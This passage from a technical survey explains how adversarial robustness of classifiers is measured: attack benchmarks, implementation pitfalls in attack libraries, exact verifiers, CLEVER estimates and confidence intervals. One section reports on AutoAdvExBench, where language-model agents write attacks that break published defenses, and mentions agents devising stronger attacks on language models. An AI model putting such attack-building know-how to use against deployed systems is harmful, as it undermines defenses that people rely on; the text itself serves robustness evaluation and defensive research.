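Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations found by any attack have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under the best attack's curve is the average of the four sizes, 2.5. Another attack finds perturbations of sizes 1, 3 and 3 for the first three images and none for the fourth, which counts as 4. Its area is 2.75, so it scores (4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5), or 83%. At ε = 3, both attacks have a success rate of 75%. At ε = 2, the best attack succeeds on 50% of the images and the other on 25%. A comparison at a single budget could therefore make the second attack look as good as the best or half as good, while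 the score reflects the whole curve.

The reference curve is stronger than the envelope that Sheatsley and colleagues used, because it takes the best attack for each image instead of one attack for each budget. It still depends on which attacks were tested, so a score of 100% would not prove that an attack had found the true minimum perturbations.

On CIFAR-10, the top scores were 98.4% under ℓ0 (for σ-zero), 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞ (for a targeted version of Auto-PGD). The one-step gradient sign method scored 62.9% under ℓ∞. The choice of attack seems to matter most under ℓ0, where the runner-up scored 85.3% and the fifth-placed attack only 39.3%. The fifth-placed attack under ℓ∞ scored 90.8%, but the two fifth places aren't directly comparable, because the ℓ0 ranking included only six implementations and the ℓ∞ ranking included 33.

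No attack scored 100% on either dataset, so a tester could have found smaller perturbations by combining attacks. The attacks at the top of each ranking all changed their step size during the search.

The most striking gap between libraries is for Auto-PGD under ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, the developers' own version scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. Auto-PGD works at a fixed ε, so AttackBench runs it at different values of ε to find the smallest at which it succeeds. With five starts at each value, the ART version used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller values.

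This gap is in the optimality score, not in the success rate at a given budget. With no limit on perturbation size, the two versions succeeded on 98.8% and 100% of images. ART's version found adversarial examples, but with much larger perturbations than necessary. In a test at one fixed ε with no limit on passes, the extra starts would if anything help, so the same setting can make an attack stronger or weaker depending on how the tester limits computation.

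The loss function can matter as much as the number of starts. On ImageNet, the developers' version of Auto-PGD scored 39.1% under ℓ∞ and 36.2% under ℓ2, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues note that the developers' version used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib's used the DLR loss.

Some implementations failed even with an unlimited budget. The Foolbox library's version of the attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* found adversarial examples for only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, although the attack had succeeded on close to 100% of inputs in its developers' tests. Cinà and colleagues also found several programming errors that made attacks crash. For example, the original code of that attack stops if its starting point fails to fool the classifier on even one image. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues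 advise testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

### Small gaps between strong attacks

Measured rates differ less between attacks when the attacks are strong and correctly implemented and the classifiers do not mask their gradients. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, compared a new attack with AutoAttack on 105 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Their attack lets the perturbation exceed ε for part of the search, then brings it back within ε. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 categories) and 4/255 for ImageNet.

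The new attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 classifiers. But on the 50 for which Pan and colleagues report detailed results, the robust accuracy measured with the new attack was at most 0.71 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack, and on most the difference was less than 0.2 points. On three of the 50, AutoAttack gave the lower robust accuracy, by at most 0.06 points.

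For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, Pan and colleagues also ran the parts of AutoAttack separately:

| Attack | Measured robust accuracy | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
| FAB | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |
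| Constraint relaxation | 67.55% | 104 | 62 |

The weakest and strongest results differ by 6.5 percentage points, far less than the gaps of tens of points in the failed defenses. Still, a tester who used only Square Attack would have missed hundreds of vulnerable images out of 10,000. The attack with the fewest passes found the most adversarial examples, so more computation did not reliably raise the success rate.

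In this table, the DLR loss did better than cross-entropy, but Sheatsley and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 for a network trained on adversarial examples. Attacks with cross-entropy outperformed otherwise similar attacks with the DLR loss in 96% of comparisons. Against an ordinary network, the two losses were about even. They suggest that cross-entropy works well because the network was trained with it. AutoAttack's DLR version targets nine wrong labels in turn and used 1.7 times as many forward passes as its cross-entropy version, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks and scored them over a range of budgets. Neither study shows that one loss is always better.

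Luck explains only part of constraint relaxation's small advantage over AutoAttack. On this network, the new attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on 18 more. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed every time on 10 of them and succeeded in between 5% and 47% of runs on the other 8. More restarts would therefore have closed part of the gap, but 10 images apparently required a different method.

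To find the source of their attack's advantage, Pan and colleagues ran it on six classifiers without letting the perturbation exceed ε. The measured robust accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points, which brought it to within 0.04 points of AutoAttack's result for the top three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Letting the perturbation exceed ε thus accounts for almost all of the attack's extra successes on those three. The reduction in computation must come mainly from other parts of the design.

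Evaluating the top two CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack took about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics processor. Across all 105 classifiers, the new attack needed on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack.

### AI agents that write attacks

An adaptive attack has to fit a particular defense, so the measured rate also depends on who designs the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* tests language models as designers. An agent, a language model that can run code and edit files, receives a defense's source code, 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget. It has to alter the images within that budget so that they fool the defense. A defense counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its ordinary accuracy.

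Carlini and colleagues collected two sets of defenses. One contains 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness, which reimplements published defenses in simple code. The other contains 51 implementations from real research projects. To find these, they searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint archive over ten years. They selected 211 papers with diverse defenses and available code, and got the code of 46 to run. (Some papers had more than one implementation.)

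In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best agent on the exercises used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of 24. The paper gives two counts of how many of the 51 real defenses the same agent broke, nine in one place and six in another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the real defenses but only 13 of the exercises.

The agents worked in four stages: run the defense on an image, obtain gradients, try an attack with a single gradient step, and extend it to many steps. The table shows on how many of the 51 real defenses each agent completed each stage, and the average robust accuracy the agent measured.

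| Language model | Ran the defense | Obtained gradients | One-step attack | Many-step attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

Average robust accuracy varied by 15 percentage points depending on which model wrote the attack, even though the defenses and budgets were the same. If an agent had returned the images unchanged, accuracy would have been 85.8%.

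Many of the failures are not evidence either way about robustness, because the agents could not get the defenses to work. Even the best agent on the real defenses could not get 20 of the 51 to run in the required form. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so breaking a defense in the benchmark does not prove that the original is weak.

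The results improved within months. The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have also devised attacks on language models that are stronger than the published ones.

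## How close do attacks come to the true worst case?

Comparing attacks can show that one misses adversarial examples, but not how many the best attack misses. To measure that, a tester needs to know which inputs have adversarial examples within the budget, or at least an upper bound on how many do. A verifier can provide this information. Given an input and a budget, it finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

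Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish complete verifiers from incomplete ones. A complete verifier settles every input if it has enough time, while an incomplete one is usually much faster but may leave some inputs undecided however long it runs.

### Turning a network into inequalities

Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input h into max(h, 0). The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Tjeng and colleagues describe each one with an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1. Suppose that h stays between l and u for every perturbation in the budget, where l is negative and u is positive. The unit's output y must then satisfy

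y ≥ 0, y ≥ h, y ≤ u × a, and y ≤ h − l × (1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal h. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then requires h to be at most 0. The conditions therefore allow only the correct output.

An ℓ∞ budget adds a pair of linear conditions for each pixel. A last condition requires some wrong label to score higher than the correct one. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves no solution exists, the input is safe within that budget.

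The linear program that Bastani and colleagues used as an attack kept every unit in its original state. The mixed-integer version lets the states vary, so it covers the whole budget. In the earlier example with one feature x, the correct label led by 1 − x − 4 × max(0, x − 0.3), and the linear program missed an adversarial example within a budget of 0.5. The mixed-integer program finds it by setting a = 1, which makes the lead 2.2 − 5x, or −0.3 at x = 0.5.

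A unit needs no extra variable if h cannot change sign within the budget. With a budget of 0.2, x − 0.3 is at most −0.1, so the unit in the example is always off. Removing such units saves a lot of time. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.5 seconds per image, and for at least half of the images the solver did not have to try any values of a. When they computed l and u as if every pixel could take any value, the average rose to 58 seconds and some images reached the 20-minute time limit.

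### Branch and bound

With 100 undecided units there are 2^100 combinations of states, or about 10^30. Verifiers avoid checking most of them through branch and bound, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes for neural networks:

1. Compute a lower bound on the correct label's lead over the whole budget. If the bound is positive, the input is safe.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit and split the problem into two parts, one with h ≥ 0 and one with h < 0.
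3. Compute a bound for each part. Discard the parts with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. Stop when no parts are left, which proves that the input is safe, or when one of them turns out to contain an adversarial example.

The bounds come from a looser version of the problem in which a may take any value between 0 and 1. The output y can then be anything from max(h, 0) up to u × (h − l) / (u − l), the line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph. This looser problem is a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Because it allows everything the network can do, a positive bound is a valid proof.

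Suppose that a single feature x starts at 0, may move anywhere between −1 and 1, and gives the correct label a lead of

0.3 + max(0, 2x) − max(0, x).

The lead never falls below 0.3, so the input is safe. But in the looser problem, the output of the second unit can be as high as (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this is 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.2, too low to prove the input safe. Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. The lead is exactly 0.3 for negative x and 0.3 + x for the rest, so both parts have positive bounds and one split completes the proof.

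According to *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), branch and bound is the core method of advanced verifiers such as αβ-CROWN. αβ-CROWN carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and can do this quickly on graphics processors. The final bound is a linear function of the pixels, so its worst case is as easy to compute as that of a linear classifier.

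### Why size is an obstacle

No known method verifies every network quickly, because the problem is NP-hard. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, give a short proof of NP-hardness for classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They start from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C".

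The reduction turns each 3-SAT clause into a small tree. With 13 clauses, each tree outputs 1 when its clause is true and −13 when it is false. An input that satisfies every clause scores 13, and any other input scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together. A method that could quickly find such inputs for every tree ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

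This result is about the hardest cases, and trained classifiers may be easier. The number of units is also a poor guide to difficulty. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, many of which could not change state within the budget, but Vidal and Ferry report in their 2026 survey that mixed-integer programs generally reach their limit at a few thousand ReLUs. SDP-CROWN, a recent relative of αβ-CROWN, scales to tens of thousands of neurons.

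Verifier developers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Vidal and Ferry write that all the top tools in recent editions combine fast bounds with branch and bound. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, adds logical reasoning about which units are on or off. Even so, most deployed networks are still far too large and complex for full verification.

### A bracket around the true rate

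Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and a verifier proves safe. Every input it counts really is safe, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. Together with the upper bound that attacks provide, this gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. A verifier proves that 520 are safe, and the classifier mislabels 390 before or after an attack. Certified accuracy is 52% and measured robust accuracy is 61%, so the true worst-case error rate on these images is between 39% and 48%. The other 90 images make up the gap of 9 percentage points. For each of them, either the attack missed an adversarial example or the verifier failed to prove that a safe image is safe.

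If 30 of the 90 images are vulnerable and 60 are safe, true robust accuracy is 58%, so the attack's figure is 3 points too high and the verifier's is 6 points too low. The tester does not know this split, but can narrow the gap between the two figures by using a stronger attack and a stronger verifier. If the attack succeeds on an image that the verifier has certified, one of the programs contains an error.

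*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example with an MNIST network under an ℓ∞ budget. The network's robust accuracy was at most 48%. A slow verifier alone certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. Running a fast verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining images, raised certified accuracy to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. The slow verifier should in principle have certified everything the fast one did, but its calculations failed to converge on some images.

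The true rate for this network is therefore between 52% and 64%. With the slow verifier alone, the upper end would have been 78%. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier, just as the success rate depends on the attack. Maleki and Adibi add that some training methods make a network easy to verify with one type of bound but not with others, so low certified accuracy may be due to a mismatch between the training method and the bound.

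### Attacks compared with exact answers

The worst-case success rate is known exactly when a complete verifier settles every input. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for an MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, so 4.38% is the true rate on those images. They also tested other networks trained to be robust, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did in every case.

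In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger an attack's perturbations are than necessary to change the classification. Their verifier, Reluplex, could handle only a few hundred units, so they trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, and a second version on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent. They tried to get each of ten images classified as each of the nine other digits, which made 90 cases.

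In each case, the Carlini–Wagner attack found an adversarial example at some distance d. Reluplex then checked whether one existed within d/2. If so, the search continued below d/2, and if not, between d/2 and d. The search stopped when it had narrowed the minimum perturbation to a range of 0.001, or when Reluplex ran out of time. The table covers the cases that finished.

| Network and budget type | Cases finished | Attack's average distance | Average true minimum | Average saving |
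|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Apart from the third row, which rests on only six cases, the attack came fairly close to the minimum. An error of this size still affects the success rate. Suppose that the true minimum perturbations of a set of images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and each is 12% below the distance that the attack finds. With a budget of 0.05, half of the images are vulnerable, but the attack succeeds only on those with a minimum of at most 0.044, so the measured success rate is 44%.

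Many individual errors were larger than the averages, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack had settled in a local minimum. Gradient descent found the true solution if they first moved the image slightly toward it, but a random first move did not help much. When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for other targets too, so attacking the same image with several targets is less of a safeguard than it seems.

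The finished cases may not be typical. On the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished cases but 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when the adversarial example was close. The network was also tiny, and the attack's error could be quite different on a large one. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) showed without a verifier that the Carlini–Wagner attack can be improved. Its attack optimizes directly within the regions where a network is linear, and it found smaller perturbations in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

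In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished on both networks under ℓ∞, adversarial training raised the average exact minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This improvement holds against every possible attack on those cases. Measuring with the attack alone would have given almost the same factor, since its average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18.

### Exact answers for decision trees

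Tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients, are common for tabular data and suit exact methods better. Kantchelian and colleagues use a mixed-integer program that finds the smallest perturbation under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞:

- Each condition in the trees, such as "income is below 30,000", gets a variable that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.
- Conditions on the same feature must agree. If income is below 30,000, it is also below 50,000.
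- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, the endpoint that supplies its output, and this leaf must match the conditions on the path to it.
- The outputs of the active leaves must add up to a score on the other side of the decision boundary.

The solver then minimizes the distance from the original input. For a feature budget, it minimizes the number of features changed, and it can weight each feature differently if some columns of a table are harder to falsify than others.

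Kantchelian and colleagues compared boosted trees and random forests with several other classifiers, including a three-layer neural network, on a handwritten-digit task. The tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to fool, although their accuracy on unperturbed digits was competitive.

The exact method can still run out of time. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a quicker alternative called Veritas, which searches a graph of the trees' leaves. Like the mixed-integer program, it finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists, or times out.

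Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how long exact verification takes for random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, using tabular data such as credit records. The time rose steeply with both the number of trees and their depth, and using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and over 1,000 times faster. Because their verifier was exact, they could also fix the success rate at about 10% of correctly labeled inputs and search for the ε that produced it. On the larger or more complex datasets, deeper trees tended to reach this rate at a smaller ε.

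### Proofs for feature budgets

For neural networks, a feature budget makes verification harder. If features range from 0 to 1, a verifier can give each feature j a variable b_j that must be 0 or 1, and require

|δ_j| ≤ b_j for every feature, and b_1 + … + b_n ≤ k.

To compute bounds, the verifier lets each b_j, which marks whether feature j changes, take fractional values. This limits the total change to k but not the number of features that change. With 784 pixels and k = 3, an attacker could then change three pixels completely or all 784 by about 0.004 each. Many of these perturbations break the real budget, so the bounds may be too weak to prove anything. If they are, the verifier has to split the problem by pixel as well as by unit, and there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels.

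Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, avoid going through these combinations. A Gaussian process classifier computes its score by comparing an input with the training examples,

score(x) = α_1 × k(x_1, x) + … + α_N × k(x_N, x),

where k(x_i, x) shrinks as x moves away from training example x_i. (This k is a function, not the feature budget.) The score varies smoothly, which makes it possible to limit how much it can change.

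Smith and colleagues study confident misclassifications, in which the classifier is sure of the right label before the attack and sure of the wrong one after it. They define "sure" using the scores of the training examples, so an attack has to move an input from the lowest 5% of these scores to the highest 5%, or the reverse. They do not use a probability of 95% as the threshold because a developer could then make a classifier look robust by shrinking all its scores until none reached 95%.

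The proof has three steps:

1. For each pixel, compute an upper limit on how much changing that pixel alone could move the score, whatever the values of the other pixels. The algorithm does this by cutting the space of inputs into boxes and assuming the worst case in each box.
2. Sort the limits from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up until the total reaches the distance between the two thresholds. The number of limits added is a lower bound on the number of pixels that an attacker must change.

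For a linear classifier, the limits are the sizes of the weights. In one of the paper's examples, the thresholds were 2.94 apart and the two largest weights were 1.26 and 1.14. Those two weights add up to only 2.40, so at least three pixels had to change.

Smith and colleagues applied the method to a Gaussian process that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and proved that a confident misclassification requires changing at least 3 pixels. They then attacked all 470 test images that the classifier had labeled confidently. The attack repeatedly chose the pixel with the largest gradient and searched for its best value. On the most vulnerable images, it needed to change only 5 pixels. The true minimum for this classifier is therefore 3, 4 or 5 pixels.

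The choice of attack mattered here too. The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues sets pixels to extreme values. This often moved the image so far from all the training examples that the score fell back toward neutral without reaching the threshold for a confident error. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack for feature budgets needed more than 5 changes.

In this bracket, the proof covers every possible image, while the attack covers only the 470 test images. With a budget of 2 pixels, the true rate of confident misclassification is 0%. With a budget of 5, the rate on the test images is above zero, but the bracket does not determine how far above. The proof also does not cover errors where the classifier is unsure before or after the change, and these may need fewer changed pixels.

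The lower bound can be loose because each limit assumes the most favorable values for all the other pixels, and no image can have the most favorable values for every pixel at once. On an artificial dataset with eight features, Smith and colleagues calculated that changing one feature could move the score by at most 0.220. An exhaustive search found that the largest change was 0.144. The thresholds were 0.321 apart, so even the loose limit was enough to prove that an attack had to change more than one feature.

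On a set of spam emails with 57 features, the method could not rule out a confident misclassification after a single change. On credit applications with 14 features, some versions of the classifier provably required at least two changes. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas et al., 2021) later applied branch and bound to the same type of classifier. Its method examines the region around one input at a time and computes bounds that converge to the true range of the classifier's output there.

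### CLEVER

For large networks, some testers use an estimate instead of a proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on an input's minimum perturbation. If the correct label leads by g and the lead can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the bound is g/L, because no smaller perturbation can cause an error. For example, if the lead is 2 and can fall by at most 4 per unit, the minimum perturbation is at least 0.5.

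This bound is valid only if L is the steepest slope anywhere in the region around the input, and finding the steepest slope is itself a hard search problem. CLEVER estimates it from a sample:

1. Choose 1,024 random points in the region, compute the size of the gradient at each, and record the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 recorded values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests this distribution for quantities that have an upper limit.
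4. Take the upper limit of the fitted distribution as L, and divide the lead by it.

Computing the score takes 512,000 gradients for each image and each wrong label. The score doesn't depend on any attack, and Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between it and the distance an attack finds may mean a stronger attack exists.

However, the score is not a guaranteed lower bound, and it is too high whenever it exceeds the distance to a known adversarial example. Weng and colleagues compared the score with the ℓ2 distance to adversarial examples found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on three ImageNet networks. For two of the networks, the score was higher on at most 4% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, it was higher on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, though usually by a small amount. The score could also be too high on the other images, because a stronger attack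 might find adversarial examples at a distance below the score.

*A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) cites Goodfellow's 2018 objection that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the minimum perturbation. The classifier from an earlier section that rounds every pixel to black or white is an example. Its gradient is zero at almost every point, so the estimate of L is close to zero and the score rises to its maximum, even if a tiny change flips the label.

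CLEVER can miss steep slopes even when its theorem applies. The theorem assumes a classifier whose slope has a limit, which excludes one that jumps, but a developer could replace each jump with a very steep ramp. The slope would then have a limit, but random sampling would still be likely to miss the ramps. If they filled one ten-millionth of the region, 512,000 random points would have only about a 5% chance of hitting one. A good fit to the Weibull distribution would not rule out such ramps, since the fit uses only the gradients that the sampling found.

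Siedel and colleagues tested the score on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For an ordinary network, the score was larger than the distance to a known adversarial example on about 15% of the correctly labeled images, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. With only 5 batches of 5 points, the share under ℓ2 rose to 37%. Computing the full version took 18.6 hours.

CLEVER did worst on a network trained with random noise and other random alterations. Under ℓ∞, 54% of its scores were too high. The average score was 0.0128, even though the attacks found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.0102. Siedel and colleagues suggest that this training made the network smooth at the random points CLEVER samples, but not in the directions an attack looks for.

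## How many test inputs does a reliable estimate need?

A tester who attacks 1,000 images and succeeds on 400 would get a slightly different success rate from another 1,000 images. The tester can calculate how much the rate is likely to vary with the choice of images, but can't tell from the success rate alone how many adversarial examples the attack missed.

### The standard error

Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds on an input drawn at random. As before, a_i is 1 if the attack succeeds on input i and 0 if it fails. With probability p, a_i is above its average by 1 − p, and with probability 1 − p it is below its average by p. Its variance, the average squared difference, is therefore

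p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent inputs add up, so the number of successes among n inputs has variance np(1 − p). The measured rate A is this number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For large n, A falls within 1.96 standard errors of p in about 95% of samples. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

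| Inputs | Margin if p = 50% | Margin if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 | ±8.3 |
| 200 | ±7 | ±4.2 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | ±1 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many inputs. The tester doesn't know the true rate p, so testers usually use the measured rate instead. Only inputs used to calculate the rate count toward n. If a classifier mislabels 150 of 1,000 images before the attack and the tester leaves those out, n is 850.

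### Rates near 0% and 100%

If an attack fails on every input, the measured rate is 0 and so is the standard error calculated from it. The 95% interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the tester were certain. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval for this reason. It contains every value of p that is compatible with the measured rate, judged by the standard error that p itself implies:

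|A − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval,

(A + z²/(2n) ± z√(A(1 − A)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the value of p, the true attack success rate, at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing the observed number of successes or fewer. Its lower end is the value of p at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing the observed number or more.

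| Successes | Standard interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 9 of 100 | 3.4% to 14.6% | 4.8% to 16.2% | 4.2% to 16.4% |
| 97 of 100 | 93.7% to 100.3% | 91.5% to 99.0% | 91.5% to 99.4% |

The counts in the last two rows come from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models that accept images. It ran each attack 100 times per model and reports Wilson intervals.

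According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, the Wilson interval contains the true value close to 95% of the time even with three attempts. This is true on average over all values of p, but not for every value. If p is 0.17% and the tester attacks 100 inputs, about 16% of such samples contain at least one success. The Wilson interval then starts at 0.18% or higher, so it misses p. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every p, but it tends to be wider.

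If no attack succeeds on any of the n test inputs, a tester may want only an upper limit on the true success rate p. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. This is about 3% for 100 inputs and 0.3% for 1,000.

### Hoeffding's bound

The standard error depends on the unknown p, and the factor of 1.96 is accurate only for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality avoids both problems. For any p and any n, the probability that the measured rate differs from p by t or more is at most

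2 × e^(−2nt²).

To keep this probability below δ, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For a margin of 3 points at 95% confidence (t = 0.03, δ = 0.05), Hoeffding's inequality gives n ≈ 2,050 inputs. The standard error gives about 1,070 for the same margin in the worst case, p = 50%. Hoeffding's figure is higher because the inequality has to hold for every distribution of values between 0 and 1. At the same confidence level, the Hoeffding margin is ±19 points with 50 inputs and ±1.4 points with 10,000.

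This sample size is always sufficient, but a smaller one is often enough, especially when p is far from 50%. It is therefore not a minimum, although Maloyan (2026) calls it one in a proposition about robustness tests in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

### The interval describes the attack

Mu and Lim point out that ordinary accuracy is an unbiased estimate of a probability, so bounds like Hoeffding's apply to it. The measured success rate is also unbiased, but it estimates p, the success rate of one particular attack. Testing more inputs narrows the confidence interval around p but doesn't reduce the gap between p and the true worst-case rate V.

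For example, the single success in 10,000 that Bastani and colleagues had with the fast gradient sign method gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.06%, yet their strongest attack on the same classifier had a rate of 7.15%. They also ran the gradient sign method on the 60,000 training images, where it succeeded four times. That sample lowers the upper limit to less than 0.02%, even further from the truth. (The classifier had learned from those images, so they are not a clean second sample.)

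In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested face-recognition networks against each attack in AutoAttack on 1,024 images. For one network, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, Auto-PGD left 78.2% of the images correctly labeled (with a sampling margin of ±2.5 points) when it used the cross-entropy loss, and none when it used the DLR loss.

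Even a high confidence limit doesn't guarantee robustness. *ARMOR++* (2026), which studies attacks on detectors of AI-generated faces and other deepfakes, reports a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit on "adversarial reliability", defined as 1 minus the attack success rate. If an attack failed on all 713 images in one of its test sets, this limit would be 99.6%. A better attack could still make the same detector misclassify every image.

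If the tester finds the exact worst case for each input, the interval applies to V, and Maloyan proves that the estimate converges to the true value as n grows. For example, Tjeng and colleagues used a verifier to compute an exact rate of 4.38% on 10,000 test images. The margin is ±0.4 points, so the true rate for digits of that kind is probably between 4.0% and 4.8%.

### A lower limit on the true rate

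An ordinary attack still supports a statement about V, though only in one direction. Let U be the true rate on the sample, the share of the n inputs that have an adversarial example within the budget. In the earlier notation,

U = (v_1 + … + v_n) / n.

If the classifier was fixed before the tester drew the inputs, and the inputs are independent, then each v_i is 1 with probability V. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, U exceeds V by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives

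V ≥ U − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − α.

The attack cannot succeed on an input that has no adversarial example, so A ≤ U. Replacing U with A can only weaken the inequality:

V ≥ A − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − α.

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the square root is 3.9 percentage points, so if the measured rate is 40%, V is at least 36.1% at 95% confidence.

The limit holds however the tester chose the attack, because probability enters only through U, and U doesn't depend on the attack. The tester can adjust the step size on the sample, pool attacks, or design a separate attack for every image. None of this requires the correction that is normally needed when someone tries many methods on the same data and reports the best.

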